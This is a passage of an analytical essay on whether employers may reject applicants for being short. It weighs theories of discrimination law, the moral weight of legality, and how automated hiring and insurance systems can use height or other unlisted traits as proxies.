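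The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan thinks discrimination law aims to reduce gaps in advantage between social groups, and so to increase their members' freedom and well-being, without placing undue burdens on employers and others. He would protect a characteristic only if one of the groups it defines is significantly more likely than another to suffer abiding, pervasive and substantial disadvantage, meaning disadvantage that lasts, affects more than one area of life, and is more than an inconvenience. The characteristic must also be one that people cannot change or that reflects a fundamental choice.

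Height does better on this test than on Foran's. It is effectively unchangeable, and Khaitan requires only that it correlate with disadvantage, so it does not matter why short men earn less. The gap in hourly pay between tall and short men in Mankiw and Weinzierl's sample was 16%, which is more than an inconvenience. Short men's higher risk of suicide suggests that the disadvantage extends beyond work. But height accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those men's wages, and many short men do very well, so whether their disadvantage is pervasive enough is a matter of judgement.

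Foran objects that Khaitan's test is too broad. People of below-average intelligence have shorter lives and lower incomes, yet hardly anyone thinks universities should have to ignore intelligence. Khaitan's theory also has trouble explaining why the law protects men and white people as well as women and Black people, since protecting the better-off groups makes gaps between groups harder to close. Khaitan answers that the law needs to appear even-handed. The same puzzle arises in Michigan, where a tall applicant can complain about an employer who prefers short ones.

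Foran's other objection is that Khaitan's test would leave religion unprotected in a hypothetical Northern Ireland where Catholics and Protestants are as hostile as they were during the Troubles but equally successful. That result seems wrong. Height may be the reverse case, with a measurable pay gap and little hostility. Someone who thinks the law should respond to contempt could reasonably leave height off the list of protected characteristics, while someone who wants the law to narrow gaps has some reason to add it.

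Neither theory is mainly about whether an employer wronged a particular applicant. Foran accepts that refusing someone a job because of their hair colour could seriously harm them, and that some discrimination is wrong without being unlawful. If legislatures followed his theory perfectly, the lack of a law on height would show that contempt for short people is not widespread, but an able applicant turned down because of a group average could still have a good complaint.

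### Reasons not to rely on the law

On 1 August 2025 it became unlawful for an employer in Minneapolis to reject an applicant for being short. A company with the same height rule at warehouses in Detroit and in Toledo, Ohio, would be breaking state law in Detroit but probably not in Toledo, unless someone could prove sex discrimination. The applicants lose the same thing in both cities. The Detroit statute may give the company an additional reason to drop the rule there, since people are entitled to rely on it, but the difference in the law can't explain what was already wrong with the rule.

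Lists of protected characteristics also depend on who campaigned for what, and when. Michigan's Act has protected height since 1977, but it did not name sexual orientation until an amendment took effect in February 2024, although courts had by then extended bans on sex discrimination to cover it. That 47-year gap does not mean that rejecting people for being short was worse than rejecting them for being gay.

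Most of the recent laws and bills cover height alongside weight, and weight seems to get more attention. Short people may therefore owe some of their legal protection to a campaign that was mostly about weight. When businesses worried that an earlier New Jersey bill would lead to frivolous lawsuits, its sponsor replied that only 1.5% of Michigan's worker discrimination complaints concerned weight, as reported in Andrew Zwicker's *Senate panel advances bill to ban discrimination on height, weight*. He gave no figure for height. Complaints may also undercount discrimination, because people who never learn why an employer rejected them do not complain.

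Lawmakers often have good reasons not to outlaw a wrong. Proving that an employer dropped two of twelve candidates for their height would be difficult and expensive, and might cost more than the interviews were worth. Lawmakers may also want to protect liberty. Foran mentions customers who refuse to use a Black-owned business, which is lawful even if it is wrong. Arneson makes a similar point about someone who befriends and dates only white people because he thinks no one else is worthy. Few people want a court to examine such choices. Michigan's employment rules do not apply when someone hires a parent, spouse or child.

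A law also has to be clear enough for people to follow. Legislators could not just forbid employers to judge anyone unfairly, because employers would not know what to do and judges would disagree about what the law meant. A list of protected characteristics is easier to apply, but it does not protect an applicant who is judged unfairly for being born in August.

The law can also forbid conduct that would otherwise be innocent. Arneson's example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if nobody minds living near people of another race. This can happen if people merely prefer not to be in the minority and occasionally move house. Arneson thinks this mild preference may not be wrong. But suppose the white families are richer and better educated, and poor children gain a great deal from growing up near such families. Segregation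 then seriously harms Black children, and the government may be justified in banning racial discrimination in housing, even though no individual choice was wrong before the ban.

Mogensen might reply that people already had a reason not to contribute to such a pattern. Arneson considers a similar objection and answers that, on many moral theories, choices can together do great harm without any one of them being wrong, since people may give some preference to those close to them and nobody has violated anyone's rights.

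The same reason could justify a ban on height rules if every warehouse in a region had such a rule, even if no single employer had wronged anyone. An employer who dropped the rule on his own would do little to help short workers and would lose five able workers per hundred, which would put him at a disadvantage to his competitors. A ban would remove that disadvantage by binding every employer.

### The libertarian view

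The economist Bryan Caplan also separates legality from morality. In *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*, published on Bet On It, he responds to a reader who says that discrimination, prejudice and even incorrect rules of thumb are all fine, and that this is the obvious libertarian position. Caplan answers that libertarians are committed only to the view that these things should be legal, "nothing more"; calling them fine is a much stronger claim.

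Caplan defends most statistical discrimination on other grounds. He considers it rational to draw conclusions from statistics, and points out that everyone does so with characteristics people can't change, as when parents prefer a female babysitter. He also rejects the idea that statistical discrimination is wrong whenever it harms someone, because it always harms people who are above average for their group, and he thinks it would be crazy to forbid all of it. But the size of the harm could matter, so we could condemn some harmful uses of statistics and accept others. A warehouse that turns away 250 able people does more harm than a parent choosing a babysitter.

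The limits he accepts are mostly matters of manners. People should usually keep quiet about the conclusions they draw, just as they should not call someone ugly. This advice suits friends better than employers. A short applicant who doesn't know about the height rule avoids an insult, but she wastes time applying and cannot challenge the decision. Scholes counted this kind of secrecy against employers.

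Another limit Caplan finds plausible is that people should give others a chance when it is little trouble, as drivers do when they let someone merge. The employer with twelve suitable candidates could follow this norm by including the two short ones in a random draw for interviews. Caplan also thinks people can promise not to use statistics. A professor could predict a student's ability more accurately by combining her marks with outside information, but universities sell students a promise to judge them on their own work. An employer who advertises that he hires on merit may have made a similar promise.

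### What the law has in its favour

While people disagree about whether height rules are fair, a society still needs a way to decide what employers may do. New Jersey's Senate was divided in its vote on a bill to prohibit height and weight discrimination. Supporters said that people face bias because of their size, while opponents doubted that the state needed to add to its already broad protections, according to Saiber's *New Jersey Senate Advances Bill to Prohibit Height and Weight Discrimination* (2026). If the bill becomes law, an employer who still thinks his height rule is fair will have good reason to obey the law, even though its passage would not prove him mistaken, because he and his opponents have to live under the same rules.

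Employers in New Jersey can use height because a bill on the question is still in committee, and employers in many other places can because nobody has raised it. In neither case have legislators decided to allow height rules, so an appeal to democratic authority cannot justify them.

People also learn from statutes what to expect. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Ban on Weight Discrimination* argued that a state ban would make workers' rights clear to workers and employers, but the bill died in committee. The absence of a law also gives a kind of notice, but as with an employer's own warning, a smoker could respond by quitting, while a short person could do nothing about their height.

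The best argument for taking the law seriously is that it can record what people have learned from experience. Legislators may hear from dozens of people who have lost jobs, while a philosopher usually considers one imaginary applicant. Courts can also demand evidence that employers would never have collected themselves. Alabama and Greece both claimed that height showed physical ability, but neither persuaded the court hearing its case that it needed a height rule. These cases show that large public employers can use a height rule for years without checking whether a strength or fitness test would serve them better, though they don't rule out that height sometimes predicts performance.

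People may get their moral views partly from the law, so public agreement with a law is weaker evidence that the law is right than it would be if people had formed those views independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a claim that ordinary intuitions about discrimination owe a great deal to the law's structure and history. For example, the Dutch respondents who thought it very unfair to base premiums on gender had lived for more than a decade under an EU ban on the practice. The ban may have shaped public opinion, reflected it, or both.

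### How much legality proves

The fact that a practice is lawful is weaker evidence than the fact that it is unlawful. Suppose, with invented figures, that the law forbids 10% of the wrongful ways in which employers choose staff and 1% of the innocent ones. Someone thinks a certain practice is as likely to be wrong as not, and then finds out whether it is lawful. The chance that it is innocent, if it is lawful, is:

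0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%

The chance that it is wrong, if it is unlawful, is:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

Learning that the practice is lawful hardly changes the original estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, because the law permits most wrongful practices and nearly all innocent ones. The 91% figure would be lower if lawmakers often banned innocent conduct to prevent a larger harm, as in Arneson's housing example.

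Legality would be better evidence if lawmakers had studied the practice and decided that it was harmless. If they would have banned a wrongful practice 80% of the time, the 52% would rise to about 83%. Few legislatures seem to have considered height this way. Those of Michigan, New York City and Minneapolis are among the ones that have voted on it, and all three made height a protected characteristic. Their votes are some evidence against height rules, but weaker evidence than they appear, because sponsors tend to push for a vote when they expect to win.

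An employer who points out that his height rule is lawful has therefore said little in its defence. He may have shown that he is unlikely to lose a lawsuit, or that a ban would be hard to enforce. He would learn more by trying to meet the standard that courts applied to Alabama and Greece, which means showing that the job requires a certain height and that no direct test would work as well. He would have trouble showing the first, because half of the applicants he rejects at the warehouse could do the work. He could show the second only if a trial shift cost too much to run, and he would have to work out the cost to know.

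## Automated decisions that use lawful characteristics

An employer who sets a minimum height knows he has set one, and a court can ask him why. Many employers, insurers and lenders now leave the choice of characteristics to software that learns from records of past workers or customers. A company can then profile people by characteristics that no law lists and that nobody at the company has thought about.

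Suppose a warehouse company has records of 10,000 past workers, with 300 facts about each and a note of whether they did the job well. A learning algorithm adjusts the weight of each fact until its predictions match the recorded results as closely as possible. Any fact that improves the predictions gets a weight, whether it is height or the web browser someone used to apply, even if no one can explain why it matters.

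Facts that predict nothing on their own can predict something together. Suppose that 60% of workers who lived nearby and applied by phone did well, as did 60% of those who lived far away and applied by computer. In the other two groups, only 40% did well. If the four groups are the same size, half of the nearby workers did well and so did half of the distant ones, so distance alone doesn't predict performance, and neither does the device. When the company combines the two facts, it finds a gap of 20 points, twice the gap between tall and short applicants in the original warehouse.

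Some of these patterns arise by chance. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) warn in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* that machine learning can pick up spurious correlations as well as undesirable ones. An insurer who tests 1,000 irrelevant facts at the usual 5% significance level can expect about 50 to look predictive. Retesting those 50 on new customers would eliminate most of them, but a careless insurer might skip this step.

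### A letter in the house number

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a real case that the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond reported in 2015. Some insurers in the Netherlands charged drivers more for car insurance if their house number included a letter, as in 10A or 40B. Hardly anyone would move to get a cheaper premium. Respondents in the Dutch survey thought a similar practice, pricing by odd and even house numbers, was very unfair.

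An address can gain a letter, such as the A in 10A, when an owner divides a building into flats, so the letter might indicate a crowded street where parked cars get scratched more often. If so, the insurer is using the letter as a proxy for parking conditions, and a driver at 10A who rents a garage pays for a risk she doesn't run.

Other companies have used facts that seem just as unrelated to the decision. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) mentions lenders that can assess borrowers by how fast they scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters. She also reports that job applicants who used Chrome did better than those who used the browser that came with their computer.

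Life insurers commonly ask applicants for their height and weight, and automated systems use both to estimate risk. Software can also estimate a person's build from photographs or video, so a system that scores video interviews may use height even if the employer left it off the application form. Employers rarely publish what their hiring software relies on, so outsiders can't tell how often it uses height.

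### Artificial immutability

Wachter is mainly interested in groups that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. People can understand some of these groups, such as dog owners or video gamers, but others are defined by a pattern of clicks or pixels that has no name. She argues that automated systems can put such characteristics beyond a person's control in practice, even though neither birth nor biology fixes them. She calls this artificial immutability and identifies five sources of it. The table applies these sources to a minimum height printed in a job advertisement and to a house-number charge that the insurer does not disclose.

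| Source | Published minimum height | Undisclosed house-number charge |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity: people don't know what the decision depends on | No | Yes |
| Vagueness: they know roughly what counts, but not how or how much | No | Yes, if the insurer says only that the address matters |
| Instability: the criteria change or give unpredictable results | No | Possibly, if the insurer keeps updating its model |
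| Involuntariness and invisibility: the data come from things people don't control or notice, such as eye movements | Involuntary but visible | People know their address but not that it counts |
| Lack of a social concept: the group makes no sense to people | No | Partly, since anyone can understand the group but few would think of it |

Short applicants can't change their height, but this isn't artificial immutability, because they know the rule, they know how tall they are, and the rule stays the same. If the insurer published the house-number charge, most of the artificial immutability would disappear, but drivers would still have to move house to avoid it. Wachter points out that disclosure has limits, since learning that an interview system tracks eye movements doesn't give applicants control over their eyes.

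She also proposes four elements of good decision criteria. They should be stable, so that people can plan, and transparent, so that people know what to plan for. They should be empirically coherent, meaning they have a proven or at least intuitive connection with the decision. They should also be normatively and ethically acceptable.

The minimum height is stable and transparent, and it is empirically coherent if good records show that taller applicants do better. Wachter gives height in basketball as an example of an acceptable connection. The remaining question is whether the warehouse rule is ethically acceptable, which is what a critic wanted the theory to answer. Wachter says that criteria should in principle depend only on things within a person's control, with exceptions such as genuine job requirements. But she leaves open when a particular use of an immutable characteristic is justified,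 and lack of control isn't enough to decide this, as the example of voting ages showed.

Her theory is more useful against the house-number charge. She has proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which would require a company to show, before using its data and methods, that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant, and that the method is accurate and reliable. A Dutch insurer would then have to give the explanation about parked cars, if there is one, instead of leaving customers to guess.

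Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, is less worried about groups like these. Using a modified version of Eidelson's account, he argues that disadvantaging people by traits with no social salience may not be morally objectionable. He also accepts the striking result that secret algorithmic discrimination may sometimes be morally neutral. This seems too generous to the insurer. A careful driver at 10A has much the same complaint as the able applicant born in August, and the insurer never told her why she pays more.

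### Student risk scores

Some automated systems give people more opportunity to change their results. In *The Ethics of Using Learning Analytics to Categorize Students on Risk* (2016), Scholes considers universities that use student data to predict who will fail or drop out. Her main concern is that the universities fail to treat students as individuals, which may affect students' sense that their actions matter. She recommends relying more on effort and on dynamic risk factors, which can change during a course, than on static ones. She also favours statistics about the particular student.

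Suppose two students each have a predicted 40% chance of dropping out. One student's score is based on her age and the school she went to, and the other's on three missed deadlines. He can lower his score by handing in the next essay on time, but she may work hard all term and still be penalised just as much for her age and school. At the start of the course, the university knows little about her beyond static facts like these. As it learns how she works, those facts should matter less, just as a group average matters less in Phelps's formula when the test is more reliable.

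Dynamic factors are not always fair. A student may miss deadlines because he works nights, and another may log in to the course website every day without reading anything. The consequences of the score also matter. A student has little reason to complain that the university used her age if a high risk score gets her free tutoring, but she has much more reason if she is refused a place on the course because of it.

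Applicants can't change their height, so an employer who wanted to use a dynamic factor, meaning one that people can change, would have to measure something else, such as how well applicants lift boxes after a day's training. Davies and Douglas (2020) note in *Learning to Discriminate* that designers could build tools that predict reoffending entirely from factors within offenders' control, but they knew of no widely used tool of that kind. Designers have a reason to keep the other factors, because leaving out anything predictive usually makes the predictions worse.

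### When height stands in for sex

Height, unlike a house number, is closely related to sex, which is a protected characteristic. A company can leave sex out of its data and still disadvantage one sex by using characteristics related to it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of promotion software that does not use employees' sex but penalises those who take more paternity leave.

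Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for warehouse work, and 60% of the men and 50% of the women can do it. Within each sex, tall and short applicants are equally likely to be able to do it. About half of the men and 3% of the women are at least 175 cm tall, as in the United States.

| | Men | Women | Share who can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm or taller | 250 | 15 | 59% |
| Under 175 cm | 250 | 485 | 53% |

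Software that has data on height but not sex will predict that taller applicants are more likely to be able. If the company interviews only people whose predicted chance is above 55%, it rejects 485 women and 250 men. With data on sex, it would have rejected all 500 women and interviewed all 500 men. Removing sex from the data therefore gives interviews to 15 more women and 250 fewer men, although the rejected men are just as likely to be able as the men who are interviewed. The software gives these men low scores because they are short and most short people are women.

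Whether height is a "proxy" for sex here depends on the definition. Deborah Hellman's *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025) sorts the existing definitions into three families. The statistical definitions are based on correlations. Under the version she takes from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, height is a proxy if it stops predicting ability once we account for sex, as it does in this example. If taller men were also better workers than shorter men, height would not meet this definition, even if the company rejected exactly the same women.

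Historical definitions depend on whether past discrimination explains the connection, and it doesn't explain why women are shorter than men. Intentional definitions depend on whether the company chose height to exclude women. The US Supreme Court took this approach in 1979, when it considered a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, over 97% of whom were men. The Court decided that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the state had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it.

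Hellman thinks all three definitions fit ordinary usage, so examples can't show which one is correct. She thinks the important question is whether a decision that relies on height should need the same justification as one that relies on sex. That depends on why sex deserves protection. She thinks it does because treating people differently by sex is especially likely to demean them, so height should count as a proxy only where using it sends a similar message. A minimum height for managers might send that message, but warehouse software that gives height a small weight probably doesn't, though women could lose more jobs because of it.

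### Whether removing the protected characteristic helps

Software could guess an American adult's sex correctly about five times in six from height alone. It could do much better if it also had the person's first name, shoe size and hobbies. Davies and Douglas consider what happens when such a combination is a perfect proxy, meaning that adding the protected characteristic would not change anyone's classification. They discuss race in criminal sentencing, but their reasoning also applies to sex in hiring.

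A system that uses a perfect proxy for a protected characteristic, such as sex, gives everyone the same result as one that uses the characteristic openly. So if discrimination is wrong because of who gets which jobs, removing sex from the data achieves nothing. People may feel less humiliated if they don't realise what the software is doing, but that does little to justify using it.

Davies and Douglas illustrate the effect on social meaning with two imaginary towns. The residents of the first town hate everyone from the second. They don't know that they are all White and their neighbours all Black, or that racism drove their neighbours' ancestors out of the first town. Once they learn this, refusing to deal with anyone from the second town takes on a racist meaning that it may not have had before. Similarly, an employer might be blameless for not realising that his software reconstructs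 applicants' sex. If he finds out and carries on using it, his decision looks much more like open sex discrimination.

An imperfect proxy is not always better than a more accurate one. In the warehouse example, a perfect proxy for sex would give the 250 short men their interviews back and take interviews away from the last 15 women. Davies and Douglas also describe a case in which a crude tool takes into account a group's poverty, which makes reoffending more likely, but misses its strong family ties, which make reoffending less likely. A system that considered both would treat members of the group more leniently.

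The size of the effect matters more than whether the data include a column for sex. Thomsen compares two artificial scoring systems in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*. In one, sex can change a person's score by 2 points while another factor can change it by 100, so sex hardly ever affects the result. The other system doesn't use sex, but a factor that correlates with sex can change the score by 5,000 points, so it may do women far more harm.

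Thomsen holds that a system discriminates directly if it uses sex, and indirectly if it uses only stand-ins for sex, such as height. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen disagree in Aarhus University's *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, where they argue that some prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination are best understood as a third form. The classification could matter a great deal in court, but it doesn't change which applicants lose interviews.

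A company that wants to protect women has to check results as well as inputs, which requires knowing applicants' sex. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes a development team that carefully checks its hiring software for gender and nationality bias. Their boss then points out that nobody has checked for bias by religion or political opinion. The team can't do so because it never collected that information.

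### One system, many employers

If a single employer's software penalises applicants for the browser they use, those it rejects can look for work elsewhere. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data. The same person may then lose one opportunity after another for the same arbitrary reason.

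Suppose ten employers use ten different systems, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of able applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject an able applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system and it always gives an applicant the same result, the chance is 20%. In both cases, able applicants receive two wrongful rejections on average and an audit of any one employer would find the same error rate, but with the shared system all the wrongful rejections fall on one able applicant in five.

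Hinsch's unreasonable burdens arise when many employers adopt the same practice. Employers that use the same software can do this without deciding to, and perhaps without knowing that the software uses height. Each might reasonably feel that it had only bought a product that other companies use.

Derek Mobley has sued Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. An applicant with as many rejections who suspected that the software had marked her down for her height would have no federal discrimination claim unless she could connect height with a protected characteristic.

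### Harm and the human alternative

Computer scientists often test software for fairness by comparing groups. They may check whether men and women get favourable results equally often, whether the predictions are equally accurate, or whether the errors are of the same kind. When groups differ, a system usually can't pass every test at once. Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that none of these kinds of equality matters in itself. Suppose cancer software is right about 99% of patients in one group and 95% in another, and nobody can improve the 95%. Making the software less accurate for the first group would make the groups equal, but only by misdiagnosing more patients.

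Thomsen argues that indirect algorithmic discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. This fits the cancer case well, but competition for a fixed number of places is more difficult, because different software would change who loses out but not how many people do. Thomsen replies that the same rejection can harm one person more than another. A tenth rejection by the same system probably harms a short applicant more than a rejection harms someone with two other offers. On this view, the house-number charge is a minor wrong, since a slightly higher premium does most drivers little harm.

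Human judgement may be worse than the software. Thomsen holds that discrimination by an automated system is a reason not to use it only if an available alternative, such as a person, another system or a simpler rule, would discriminate less badly. A manager who has never read any research on height may still find tall candidates more impressive, and may sincerely deny it. A company can test its software by entering the same application at 165 cm and 185 cm and comparing the scores, but it can't make the manager repeat an interview with only the candidate's height changed.

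Automation doesn't guarantee better decisions. Software that learns from the manager's past decisions will reproduce his preference for tall people and apply it more consistently than he did. Wachter cites Amazon, which abandoned a recruiting tool that favoured men. Thomsen notes research in which COMPAS, a tool used in American bail decisions, predicted reoffending no better than untrained people, although other tools have done better than humans. Software does have the advantage that a company can find and correct such faults if it looks for them.

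### What EU and US rules require

EU discrimination law gives little protection to people judged on characteristics it does not list. The main directives, as Regoli and colleagues summarise them, cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, some of them only at work. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is broader, prohibiting discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, but it binds public authorities and not, at least directly, private companies. New consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, extend the Charter's grounds to lending. A borrower refused a loan for being short might therefore have an argument that a job applicant lacks.

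Data protection law also covers height and house numbers because they are personal data, so a company may collect them only if they are relevant and necessary for its purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, allowing them if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly agrees. People can generally ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result.

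The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or prices life and health insurance. Companies will have to manage the quality of their data, arrange human oversight and tell people when they use such a system on them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so an insurer could charge drivers more for having a letter in their house number without meeting these duties.

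No US federal law gives every rejected job applicant a right to an explanation. Lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, whatever those reasons are. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report from an outside agency, an employer must give the applicant a copy so that they can correct mistakes. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, but only for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers there must also tell applicants which characteristics the tool assesses. From January 2027, California will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated systems for important decisions, and to explain on request how they reached a decision.

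These rules mostly concern notice, explanation and review. A driver in the Netherlands can find out that the letter raised her premium, and perhaps have an employee review her case, but the employee may confirm the price.

### Checking one hiring system

Suppose a company with warehouses in Toledo and Rotterdam uses software that scores applicants on work history, a reasoning test and height. In one round, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the 300 with the highest scores get interviews. The company then runs the software again with everyone's height set to the same value.

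| | With height | Without height |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 155 | 145 |
| Women interviewed | 145 | 155 |
| Able people interviewed | 212 | 210 |

Using height takes interviews away from 40 people and gives them to 40 others. Of those who lose an interview, 24 can do the job, compared with 26 of those who gain one.

In Toledo, the company would probably pass a legal check. Ohio does not protect height, and 29% of the women get interviews compared with 31% of the men. The women's rate is 94% of the men's, well above the four-fifths threshold. In Rotterdam, the company would also have to show that it needs data on height, which would be difficult when the gain is two able people in 300. If the software decides alone, the company would also need one of the permitted grounds for doing so.

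The moral check is less favourable to the company, although counting harms alone doesn't show that using height is wrong. If the company drops height, 24 able shorter people gain interviews and 26 able taller people lose them. But when it uses height, those 24 miss out because of a group average they can't change. If other warehouses in Toledo use the same software, the same people are likely to miss out there too.

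The company could also do better by giving a reliable lifting test to just the 80 applicants whose interviews depend on height. Since 50 of them can do the job, it could fill all 40 places with able people and interview 226 able people in total, 14 more than it does by using height. If even that cost too much, it could draw the 40 places at random. It would then interview 211 able people on average, one fewer than with height, and each of the 80 would have an even chance of an interview.
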